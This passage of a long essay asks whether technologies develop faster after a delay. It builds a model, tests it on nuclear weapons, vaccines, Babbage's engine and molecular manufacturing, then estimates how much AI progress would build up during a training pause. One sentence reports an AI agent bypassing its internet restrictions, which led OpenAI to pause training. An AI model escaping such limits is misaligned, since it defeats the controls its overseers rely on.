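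AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the same two extremes for AI. After a pause, progress might return to where it would have been, or it might resume at its old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. The author expects something in between but does not know where, and notes that progress in a field brings in money, staff and better research tools. Stopping the field removes those too, which makes a full recovery less likely.

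A fixed minimum development time matters most after long delays. Suppose no project can finish in under five years because staff need that long to train. A project that starts today takes six years, so the minimum doesn't affect it. One that starts in year 10 takes five years instead of the seven months it would take without the minimum, so the technology arrives in year 15. Once the delay exceeds about fourteen months, each further year of delay postpones arrival by a full year and doesn't shorten development any further.

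How much lost skill matters depends on whether better tools can make up for it. Suppose a team completes 43 per cent of a project in four years, then stops for ten years when it is two years from finishing. If tools keep improving during the halt, the team finishes about a month after restarting. If it has forgotten everything and must repeat the first four years' work, it takes about eight weeks, because the new tools make the old work quick. If tools don't improve during the halt, it takes 2.0 years with its skill intact and 2.9 years if it has forgotten everything. But if only practice can restore the skill, the team needs at least five years, whatever its tools. Iraq's nuclear programme fits this last case better. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a shortage of skilled people held it back despite the equipment Iraq had bought, although an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 also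 slowed it down.

Extra effort can offset some of these limits. Effort may jump when a ban ends, because investors may have money waiting and rivals may all start at once, though a large jump is less likely if the government relaxes its limits gradually. After a ten-year delay, tripling the effort cuts development from 2.3 years to one year if half of tool growth continued, and from 6.0 years to 3.5 if none did. So development can speed up even when the tools have not improved. Getting back to seven months would take nearly six times the effort in the first case and 32 times in the second. More money cannot shorten steps that take a fixed time.

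### Four kinds of delay

Which of these limits apply depends on who stops work and at what stage. A halt that covers only the last stage leaves designers, toolmakers and trainees at work. After the United States stopped nuclear testing, weapons scientists tried to train their successors on simulated tests (Gusterson 2005). Simulation preserves some of the skill, though many experienced designers doubted that it could replace real tests. AI Impacts similarly argues that a halt on releasing AI systems would not stop developers from learning as they train new ones.

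If only some actors stop, the others keep developing the tools and may finish first. Those who stopped then benefit from spillover, the knowledge and tools that followers get from the first developers. Sometimes the most useful thing they learn is that the technology works. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic bomb research effort until 1945, when the American bombs showed that such a weapon was possible and Stalin made building one a top priority.

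The table applies the model to the twenty-year project and a ten-year delay. Without a delay, the technology would arrive 6.0 years from now.

| Kind of delay | What keeps accumulating | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Work never begun | Tools and knowledge that other fields want for themselves, but no skill in the technology | Development takes 0.57 years if all tool growth continues and 6.0 if none does. With a five-year minimum for training, it takes at least five. |
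| All work halted, after four years | Tools with other users. Written results survive, but skill fades and the field's own tools stop improving. | Development takes about a month after the restart if all tool growth continues and 2.0 years if none does. Relearning lost skill adds to this, and could make it five years. |
| Only the last stage halted, with a tenth of the work left | Designs, parts, trained staff and the field's own tools | Development takes about three weeks once the halt ends, unless the last stage includes a test of fixed length. |
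| Only some actors halted, leaving half the effort | Almost everything, in the hands of those who continue | The technology arrives 7.8 years from now, before the delay is over. |

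## Did other technologies develop faster because they came late?

In the model, a project that starts ten years late takes between seven months and six years, depending on how much its tools have improved during the delay. Historical cases could narrow that range, but few allow a clean comparison. Governments seldom stop work on a technology and later allow it again, and no one can observe the same project starting both early and late.

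### The search for overhangs

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies whose progress had followed a clear trend, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then grown quickly until it was back on the trend. An important input, such as engines for cars or steel for large structures, also had to keep improving during the pause and drive the recovery. He excluded pauses with a technical cause because they are a poor guide to what happens after a government imposes and then lifts a ban.

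Heninger looked for technologies that developed faster because they came late, and his one-word summary of the result is "No". He used several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts had compiled 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

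The closest match was the land speed record. After 1939, drivers set one new record in 1947 and made little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but the record never quite returned to its pre-war trend, and another pause followed. The Second World War had turned industry to other work, but it had also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Few people put much money into fast cars, and Heninger thought someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

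In two other graphs, progress slowed and then sped up, but the pattern came from changes in design, not from delaying the technology. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up because one generation needed three design changes at once, where most had needed only one. Particle accelerators improved slowly whenever physicists had got most of what they could from a design, and quickly when a new design came in.

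Heninger looked at American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, as an example of a ban that later ended. Industry improved a great deal in those years, and distillers abroad kept working, so alcohol should have become cheaper to make, but he could not find comparable cost figures. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost, but they were also much poorer in 1933.

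AI Impacts offers several possible reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave restrictions behind. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs also improve less. The first reason explains why we rarely see a ban end, but not what would happen if one did. The others are reasons to expect slow progress even after all restrictions are lifted, and they match limits already in the model.

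### What readers objected to

Several readers thought Heninger's answer was too confident. One pointed out that worldwide pauses in important technologies hardly ever happen, so a lack of examples may only mean a lack of pauses. This is hard to settle from Heninger's study because he searched for graphs with a recovery and then looked for the cause of the pause. He did not list every pause with an outside cause and count how many ended in fast growth, so his study doesn't show how often that happens. He reports that many of the pauses he saw led to similar or slower growth, but not how many of those had an outside cause.

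Another objection was that an overhang need not bring a technology fully back to its old trend. The argument against delay requires only that late development is fast. In the basic model, the late project is fast but never fully catches up, so a search for full recoveries could miss such a case.

Readers also disagreed with Heninger about nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. If the trend of 1963 to 1966 had continued until 2023, reactors would have become about a million times cheaper, yet advocates of lighter rules hope to make them only ten times cheaper. Heninger inferred from this that people don't expect technologies in other fields to catch up fully, though he doubted that the trend would have lasted so long. One reader replied that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built.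 This reader expected that if the rules changed, the industry would grow slowly while it trained workers and rebuilt its supply chain, then faster.

Warships were the most serious candidate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' fleets until 1936, while designers kept improving the aircraft that would fly from carriers. When a reader raised this case, Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. The American navy between the wars seemed to show an overhang, and the Italian navy possibly did, but the other great powers' navies did not.

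A writer on naval history then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data, which mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. On these figures, American tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but the United States was at war for most of that time and would have built a great many ships with or without an earlier treaty. Better aircraft made the new carriers more useful and a much larger budget paid for them, but the tonnage figures don't show how much each contributed to the growth. Heninger kept his conclusion that overhangs are uncommon.

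All his graphs describe technologies that people were already making, so they are much more relevant to what happens when work resumes after a halt than to Phoenix's case, in which serious work had never begun. We need projects that started late to study that case.

### Babbage's engine

Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2, a machine for calculating and printing mathematical tables, between 1847 and 1849. In 1985, 136 years after he finished the design, London's Science Museum decided to build it. According to Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2*, the museum completed the main part in June 1991 and added the printing mechanism in 2002. The builders had late-twentieth-century machine tools, but they still needed about six years for the main part and seventeen for the whole engine.

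Part of the reason, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, is that Babbage's twenty large drawings show how the mechanisms work but do not specify the materials, the methods of manufacture, the finish or how exact each part had to be. One of the builders recalled in Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine* that all 8,000 of the engine's parts needed new drawings. The team first made a small trial section, which took four years instead of the one they expected.

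Babbage had spent eleven years on an earlier, larger engine and finished about half of its 25,000 parts, or roughly 1,100 a year. The museum averaged fewer than 500 parts a year over the seventeen years. The comparison is rough, since the museum was still looking for sponsors when its exhibition opened in 1991, but it gives no sign that a century and a half of better tools made this machine quick to build.

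However, the museum had committed to an old design. Anyone who only wanted mathematical tables in 1985 could have produced them on an ordinary computer in an afternoon. Better tools had made the task very fast by making Babbage's machine unnecessary, and developing those tools took other people a century of work, much of it on calculating machines.

Babbage may not have needed better tools. According to Freitas and Merkle, he demonstrated a working section of about 2,000 parts in 1832. The museum's engine is weaker evidence. Tech Monitor reported that the museum meant to prove that politics and money had defeated Babbage, but the builders used modern machining, so their engine mainly shows that the design was sound. If a lack of money and organization stopped him, waiting for better workshops would not have helped.

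### The COVID-19 vaccines

Researchers designed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 much faster than anyone could test them. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making a protein from the virus. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) explains that the body's ribosomes, the molecular machines inside every cell, use these instructions to make the protein. A designer therefore only has to choose the protein's sequence and write the matching code.

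Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, researchers at the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine. They gave the vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March and began the final trial, with about 30,000 people, on 27 July. American regulators authorized it on 18 December.

Designing the vaccine thus took two days out of more than eleven months. Human trials took about nine months and included steps that no computer can shorten. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Enough people then had to catch the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated with the rest.

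Vaccine development before human trials was faster with a later start. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, American government researchers took about twenty months to get from the virus's genome to a first human trial. For COVID-19 in 2020, they took 65 days, roughly nine times faster, though the earlier vaccine was of a different type. Money helped shorten the rest of the timetable. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages that they would normally have run one after another.

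The fast development of the Covid-19 mRNA vaccine depended on decades of earlier research in the same field, so it would be misleading to call it a technology that gained from delay. Researchers had been injecting mRNA into animals since about 1990, and by 2017 others had worked out how to hold the key protein of a related coronavirus in the right shape. Development took eleven months counting from January 2020, but about thirty years counting from the first mRNA experiments. If everyone had stopped mRNA research in 1990 and waited for better computers, nobody could have designed the vaccine in two days.

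### Later nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons offer more cases, because ten countries built them after starting at different dates. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared every project in which leaders had decided to pursue a bomb, counting the years from that decision to the first successful test or, in a few cases, to a usable but untested weapon. Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, and also recorded how long each country took to get from its first test to a two-stage hydrogen bomb. The table combines both comparisons.

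| Country | Start of project | Years to first bomb | Further years to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | 8 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | 2 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Unknown |
| India | 1964 | 10 | 24 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Unknown |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Never built |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | 10–11 |

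The first country to build a nuclear bomb was also the fastest. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, after an average of about seventeen years. Countries had abandoned six others, and Iran's was unresolved after a quarter of a century.

Hymans acknowledged that some of his dates are disputable. He dated the end of the North Korean project to 2009 because he thought the 2006 test had failed, while Laderman and colleagues count 2006 as the first test. He dated the start of the British project to 1946, although a British Academy chronology shows that ministers authorized work on the weapon itself only in January 1947. Changes of this size would not reverse the trend.

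Nuclear weapons proved harder to build than experts had expected. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialized countries could produce bombs without much difficulty. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, later put the cost at a hundred million dollars, the same figure Phoenix gave for molecular manufacturing. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

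Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, blamed bad management for the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects. The early projects mostly belonged to states whose leaders let scientists and engineers run their own work. Many later ones belonged to states where a ruler could overrule the experts or set them against each other. China was poor and in turmoil, but its project had a leader who protected the scientists, and it finished three years ahead of schedule. Hymans thought international controls explained less, because they were weak until the early 1990s and projects had slowed well before then. He also thought the Israeli raid of 1981 had prompted Iraq's weapons project, though others have seen the raid as a setback for Iraq.

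Even if Hymans is right, the later projects might have taken longer still without better tools. The countries that started late also differed from those that started early, since most of the states with the strongest laboratories had either built a bomb by 1970 or decided against one. Britain and France are a closer match than most. They had similar economies, started eight years apart and took six years each. But Britain had help from people who had worked at Los Alamos, so later tools may have saved France some time even though both projects took equally long.

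The Livermore laboratory ran something close to an experiment on the design stage alone. From the spring of 1964 to April 1967, it had young physicists work on designing a nuclear bomb using unclassified information. New documents from the National Security Archive (2025) show that the laboratory had expected the test to last a year. The physicists knew that a bomb could work, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They spent about three person-years on the design over three calendar years. Los Alamos, with its staff of thousands, had taken slightly less than three years.

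A later start had therefore greatly reduced the labour but not the calendar time, though two or three people working part-time could not be expected to work quickly. A country with the design would still have needed plutonium. The experiment's reports estimated that a reactor and the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and require several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still regards access to such material as the largest barrier.

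Most of the early followers went from a first nuclear test to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, but India and North Korea took longer. India's 24 years are a poor measure of difficulty, because it held no tests between 1974 and 1998. Laderman and colleagues credit North Korea with a "pronounced late-mover advantage", since it claimed a hydrogen bomb after only six tests. But that advantage was in the number of tests rather than in time, and China had managed the same step by its fifth test, in just over two years. China took about twenty years to master gas boosting, a way of getting more energy from a smaller warhead, which the United States had mastered within six years.

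Every country in the table except the United States was a follower and could benefit from spillover. A country that had started in 1970 in a world without nuclear weapons would have had better computers than Los Alamos did, but no spillover. The speed of fast followers such as the Soviet Union is therefore not evidence that a late first developer would be fast. The slow followers show that good tools and spillover are not enough if the program is badly organized.

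### Molecular manufacturing since 2003

The remaining test is the technology that Phoenix forecast. In a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, he predicted that it would take ten to thirty years to develop, which meant it would arrive between 2013 and 2033. By 2026 nobody had built an assembler, let alone a nanofactory. The forecast could still prove right, but only about seven years remain, which is less than his shortest estimate for all the work.

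We can check his predictions about effort sooner. He wrote that developing the technology would "surely become a priority within a few years", and he expected many laboratories to be building it by about 2013 if it was not already widely available. GiveWell reviewed the field in 2015 and found no focused research and development programme. The few organizations devoted to the subject were tiny. The Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

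Nanotechnology under a broader definition was well funded. The American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015. Its planners originally wrote about building large structures atom by atom, but as Works in Progress describes, the programme came to define its subject as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. That definition included coatings, fine powders and bulk-made nanotubes, and most of this work had little to do with assemblers.

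The tools did improve. Researchers can now design new proteins, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines. They have also become steadily better at folding DNA into chosen shapes, including three-dimensional ones. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who has drawn up plans for the field, and others support using such structures as the frame of a molecular 3D printer. Drexler described to GiveWell a similar device that would work in liquid and place materials to within about a nanometre. It would be too floppy to position small molecules exactly, so it would be a step towards a nanofactory rather than a small version of one. The printer was still a proposal in 2022.

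Phoenix correctly expected enabling technologies to keep improving without a nanofactory project to pay for them, but the many projects he predicted did not follow. A cheaper technology attracts more builders only if they believe it will work and want it enough to pay for it. The American National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society had given them little reason for confidence. The Academy thought nobody could yet predict what such systems would achieve, and the Society had seen no evidence that they were possible.

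It is harder to say whether the better tools have shortened development time, because development in the sense used here has not started. The only evidence is forecasts, which have hardly changed. In 2015, twelve years after his article, Phoenix still thought, as did Drexler, that the technology might take up to a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. In 2022, Works in Progress reported a claim by the engineer J. Storrs Hall that the technology's benefits could come in a decade or two if people pursued it urgently.

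Under the model, those forecasts should have shrunk. If the relevant tools had doubled in power every two years, a project that needed ten years in 2003 would have needed about fourteen months in 2015. Either the tools that matter most improved far more slowly than computers did, or the ten-year estimate was too low. The cost estimates suggest the same. Phoenix had thought that $100 million might pay for the whole programme by about 2013. In 2015, the physicist Richard Jones told GiveWell that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

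Jones and Drexler disagreed about why progress had been slow. Jones thought the science was hard. If so, a project started today might still run into problems that better microscopes and computers do not solve. Drexler thought progress was slow because people had not agreed on whether the technology was feasible or how to build it. If he is right, one determined government or company could still start a serious programme, and its development time would be the first real measurement of how much time the delay had saved.

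## Would AI progress speed up after a pause?

Several companies are developing AI on a huge scale, whereas nobody has ever had a serious molecular manufacturing programme to pause. Researchers also measure how fast the main inputs to AI development are growing, so we can estimate what would build up during a pause and how much faster development might go afterwards.

### Where the overhang argument comes from

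Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, asked whether hardware or software would hold back human-level AI. If developers have the right program but computers are barely powerful enough to run it, the first such AI will be slow and expensive, with few copies. If the hardware comes first, whoever finds the right program can run many copies at once, or a few very fast. The longer the software takes to develop, the more hardware there will be to run it on.

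Suppose that an AI as capable as one engineer needs $100 million of chips today, and that a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing power each year, the recent rate for AI chips. If developers find the program for such an AI in ten years instead of now, the same $100 million will buy enough chips to run 54 artificial engineers instead of one. Nick Bostrom called this a hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014) and treated it as one reason to expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

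The argument against a pause applies this reasoning to a deliberate halt. Suppose governments stop companies from training the most capable AI models for several years, while chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods. The first model trained after the halt could then be a much bigger advance than usual.

AI Impacts set two conditions for AI progress to speed up after a pause. The limit has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Progress also has to catch up to where it would have been without the pause, not just resume its old rate. A limit could end suddenly because a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival and repeals it. Whether progress could catch up depends on what accumulates during the pause.

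### Computing power after three years

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, a three-year pause would forgo 125-fold growth (5 × 5 × 5). Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold a year, so the three-year figure could be between 64 and 216.

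Only part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, which compounds to a factor of 3.3 over three years. The remaining factor of 38 comes from spending more, either on additional chips or on using them for longer. Epoch also estimates separately that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which gives a similar factor of 43.

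Chips improve in spurts, so performance per dollar might grow by more or less than a factor of 3.3 during a three-year pause. It grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The long-run rate looks steadier. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 was in 2016, which is also about 49 per cent a year.

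Higher spending is different because it adds computing power only if somebody buys the chips. A developer that kept its money in the bank for three years could afford a training run 3.3 times larger than before on the same budget. To make up the full 125-fold increase, it would have to spend 38 times as much, and it would need a data centre to house the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that waited until the end of the pause to order one would start its largest run about two years later.

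Other buyers may make up for the lost demand for chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through the pause and few chips wore out, the world would end the pause with about 16 times as much AI computing power as it has today. If spending on chips stayed flat instead, better chips would still bring the total to about six times today's.

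How many AI chips companies would keep buying during a pause depends on what governments halted. In the data behind Epoch's chip estimate, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion in late 2025, so chip makers now depend heavily on demand for AI. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of this computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and a pause on frontier training would leave companies free to run the models they already had. A ban on most uses of AI would hurt chip makers much more.

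Even if chip sales kept growing, a 16-fold increase would fall well short of 125-fold. The largest training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of new computing power, which can't continue for ever. A run that used 1 per cent of the world's AI chips today would use 8 per cent in three years, unless developers trained for longer. Developers have been taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on it is rising fourfold a year. Within a few years the top companies may hold so much of the total that they can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Part of the 125-fold growth might then never have happened, with or without a pause.

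A determined developer could still scale up quickly by outbidding others for chips. Chips used to answer customers' questions can also train models, so the developer could rent or buy eight times its previous share of the world's supply as soon as the pause ended. This would be expensive, and rivals would probably be trying to do the same.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter piece that gives its author's own view, puts the saving at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gave a higher overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 200-fold. Scher wrote for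 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

A rate of tenfold a year compounds to 1,000-fold over three years, and 20-fold a year compounds to 8,000-fold. An older estimate of threefold a year, by Ho and colleagues (2024), compounds to only 27-fold. These differences affect the outcome of a pause more than any uncertainty about chips does.

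Scher measured performance by models' average scores on ten benchmarks. For each level of performance, he found the model that reached it with the least training compute (the total calculation used to train it) and measured how quickly that minimum fell over time. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave about 60-fold, the number in the title, but he lowered his overall estimate after considering other evidence.

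Much of the gap between the threefold and 20-fold estimates comes from what each one counts. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns to predict text. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

He also included distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model and can take far less computing power to train. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computing power used to train the teacher. A later paper by Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of its main analysis and found a rate of about sixfold a year. That analysis used only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, to estimate how capability depends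 on computing power. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues used a method like Scher's and found a median of about tenfold a year.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, doubted Scher's method because its rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to tens of thousands of times a year. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for most of the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah agreed he had been wrong about the two models but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks.

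Shah's other concern was that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. This happened in Scher's own check, which compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggested. Both forecast how much less computing power a developer would need in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was 20 times less, and Shah's was about 13 times less. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for this kind of progress.

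Scher measured catch-up algorithmic progress, the speed at which developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The capabilities a developer could reach right after a pause depend on how far new methods would push the best models beyond the old limit. Distillation can bring a small model closer to its teacher, but does little to push it past the teacher. Scher's 8,000 therefore doesn't measure how much extra capability would be available when a pause ends.

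Catch-up progress matters more for whether developers can evade the limit. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any training run above 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth as much. If the computing power needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold a year, a developer could do so without inspection about three and a half years after its release. If it falls tenfold a year, this would take 20 months, and if it falls 20-fold, 16 months. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would mean inspecting more and more runs.

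### Would research continue without large runs?

During a pause, researchers could clean up training data, write better exercises for models to practise on and test ideas on small models, all without training a frontier model. Epoch AI argues that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Tenfold annual progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that by themselves.

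Some improvements save more computing power at larger scales. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To reach the same result, the Transformer needed about six times less computing power at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to modern training runs, the researchers attributed most of the past decade's gains to a few changes of this kind. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, but their conclusions extend to 10²³, which is 100,000 times larger.

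If they are right, a limit on large runs would also slow the measured progress of algorithms. Researchers would get less out of their best ideas and couldn't be sure which ones worked at full scale. Some of the missing gains would appear quickly when larger runs resumed, but developers would first have to find out which ideas worked only in small models.

### How much progress would be waiting?

We can combine computing power and algorithms by multiplying them. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve *a*-fold, normal progress multiplies the product by 5*a* a year. Let C be the increase in computing power available for the largest run after the pause, and A the improvement in algorithms during it. The amount of normal progress waiting at the end, in years, is

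ln(C × A) / ln(5*a*).

The table applies this to a three-year pause, on the assumption that the largest run uses the same share of the world's AI chips before and after the pause. It uses 16 for C if chip sales keep growing and 6 if spending on chips stays flat.

| What happens during the pause | Years of progress waiting, if algorithms normally improve 3-fold a year | Years of progress waiting, if algorithms normally improve 10-fold a year |
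|---|---|---|
| Chip sales keep growing and research continues | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Chip spending stays flat and research continues | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Chip sales keep growing and research stops | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Chip spending stays flat and research stops | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Research affects how fast AI progresses after a pause more than chips do. If researchers keep working during the pause, developers could recover roughly two to two and a half of the three lost years in their first large training run, which might take months. If research stops as well, they recover a year at most. A sudden advance is therefore most likely after a pause that applies only to the largest training runs.

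Developers do not recover the full three years in any row. In the first row, where algorithms improve threefold a year, the pause still delays the technology by about ten months, plus the time it takes to train the model. Developers could recover the full three years only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by spending far more than before.

The actual recovery would be smaller for several reasons. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A company that skips the intermediate sizes has to find their problems all at once, and it would also have missed three years of data on how customers use new models.

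How the limit ends matters as much as how much unused computing power has built up. Suppose regulators let the largest permitted training run grow tenfold a year instead of abolishing the limit. If the world's AI computing power had grown 16-fold during the pause and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would need about two years to use up the backlog. Training runs would grow twice as fast as they do now over that period, but they would not jump all at once.

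### What recent evidence can show

The cost of using AI has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold a year when the paper adjusted for cheaper hardware and looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

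This is close to Shulman and Sandberg's concern about the number of copies. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year through a three-year pause, the same budget would pay for 125 to 1,000 times as many copies of a given AI by the end. But prices have been falling while companies trained bigger models, which they could use to train smaller ones. During a pause on frontier training, developers would have no new bigger models to use this way.

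Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. The best of these models are usually a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months; Epoch AI had earlier measured three. In October, the lag in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its true size. Frontier performance also reaches consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

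The lag between the leading company and its followers is more useful for predicting the effects of a partial pause than a global one. If one leading company stopped alone, its followers could pass it within months, and there would be no sudden advance when it resumed. If everyone stopped training frontier models, followers could catch up to the existing frontier during the pause, and more companies would then be ready to start a record-breaking training run when it ended.

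American controls on chip exports to China offer a different kind of evidence, since they restrict an input instead of stopping the work. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them. In the data behind Epoch AI's chip estimate, buyers spent about $12 billion on H20s in 2024 and got about a third as much computing power per dollar as H100 buyers. At the usual rate of improvement, that puts H20 buyers more than two and a half years behind. The comparison is based on peak calculating speed and excludes memory, so the disadvantage in practice may have been smaller.

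Chinese developers have stayed much closer to the frontier than that. When Epoch AI measured the six- to seven-month lag, it rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model for cyber skills. Chinese companies also seem to have evaded the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

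We can't tell from these figures how much the controls slowed China's progress, because we don't know how capable Chinese models would have been without them. We also can't tell what would happen if Chinese companies suddenly got unrestricted access to chips. But the figures suggest that developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better methods and other people's discoveries, so limiting hardware alone is a weak way to stop progress.

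In 2026 two leading developers paused some of their training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' cyber skills and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI was pausing other training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions.

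Pauses this short are hard to detect in the results. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities rises by about 14 points a year, or half a point in two weeks. In September the leading model scored 166, and the next two scored 164 and 162. A complete two-week stop would be invisible next to those two-point gaps, each of which equals about seven weeks of progress. The pauses also covered only some of the work, while researchers, chip makers and most rivals carried on.

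The 2026 pauses are more informative about how voluntary limits end. OpenAI alone decided when to resume its largest run, and it resumed within weeks. No outside body controlled how quickly training resumed. A longer pause on the same terms would meet AI Impacts' condition that the limit end suddenly.

### Objections to the overhang argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for AI development to stop in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they argue against the idea that companies should advance quickly so that the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computers. Under that plan, no discovery could suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs, because there would be no spare hardware to run them.

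Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could cross a threshold anyway. Even one that used a large share of the world's computing power might invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. If they are right, AI progress may not stay steady even if it is steady now.

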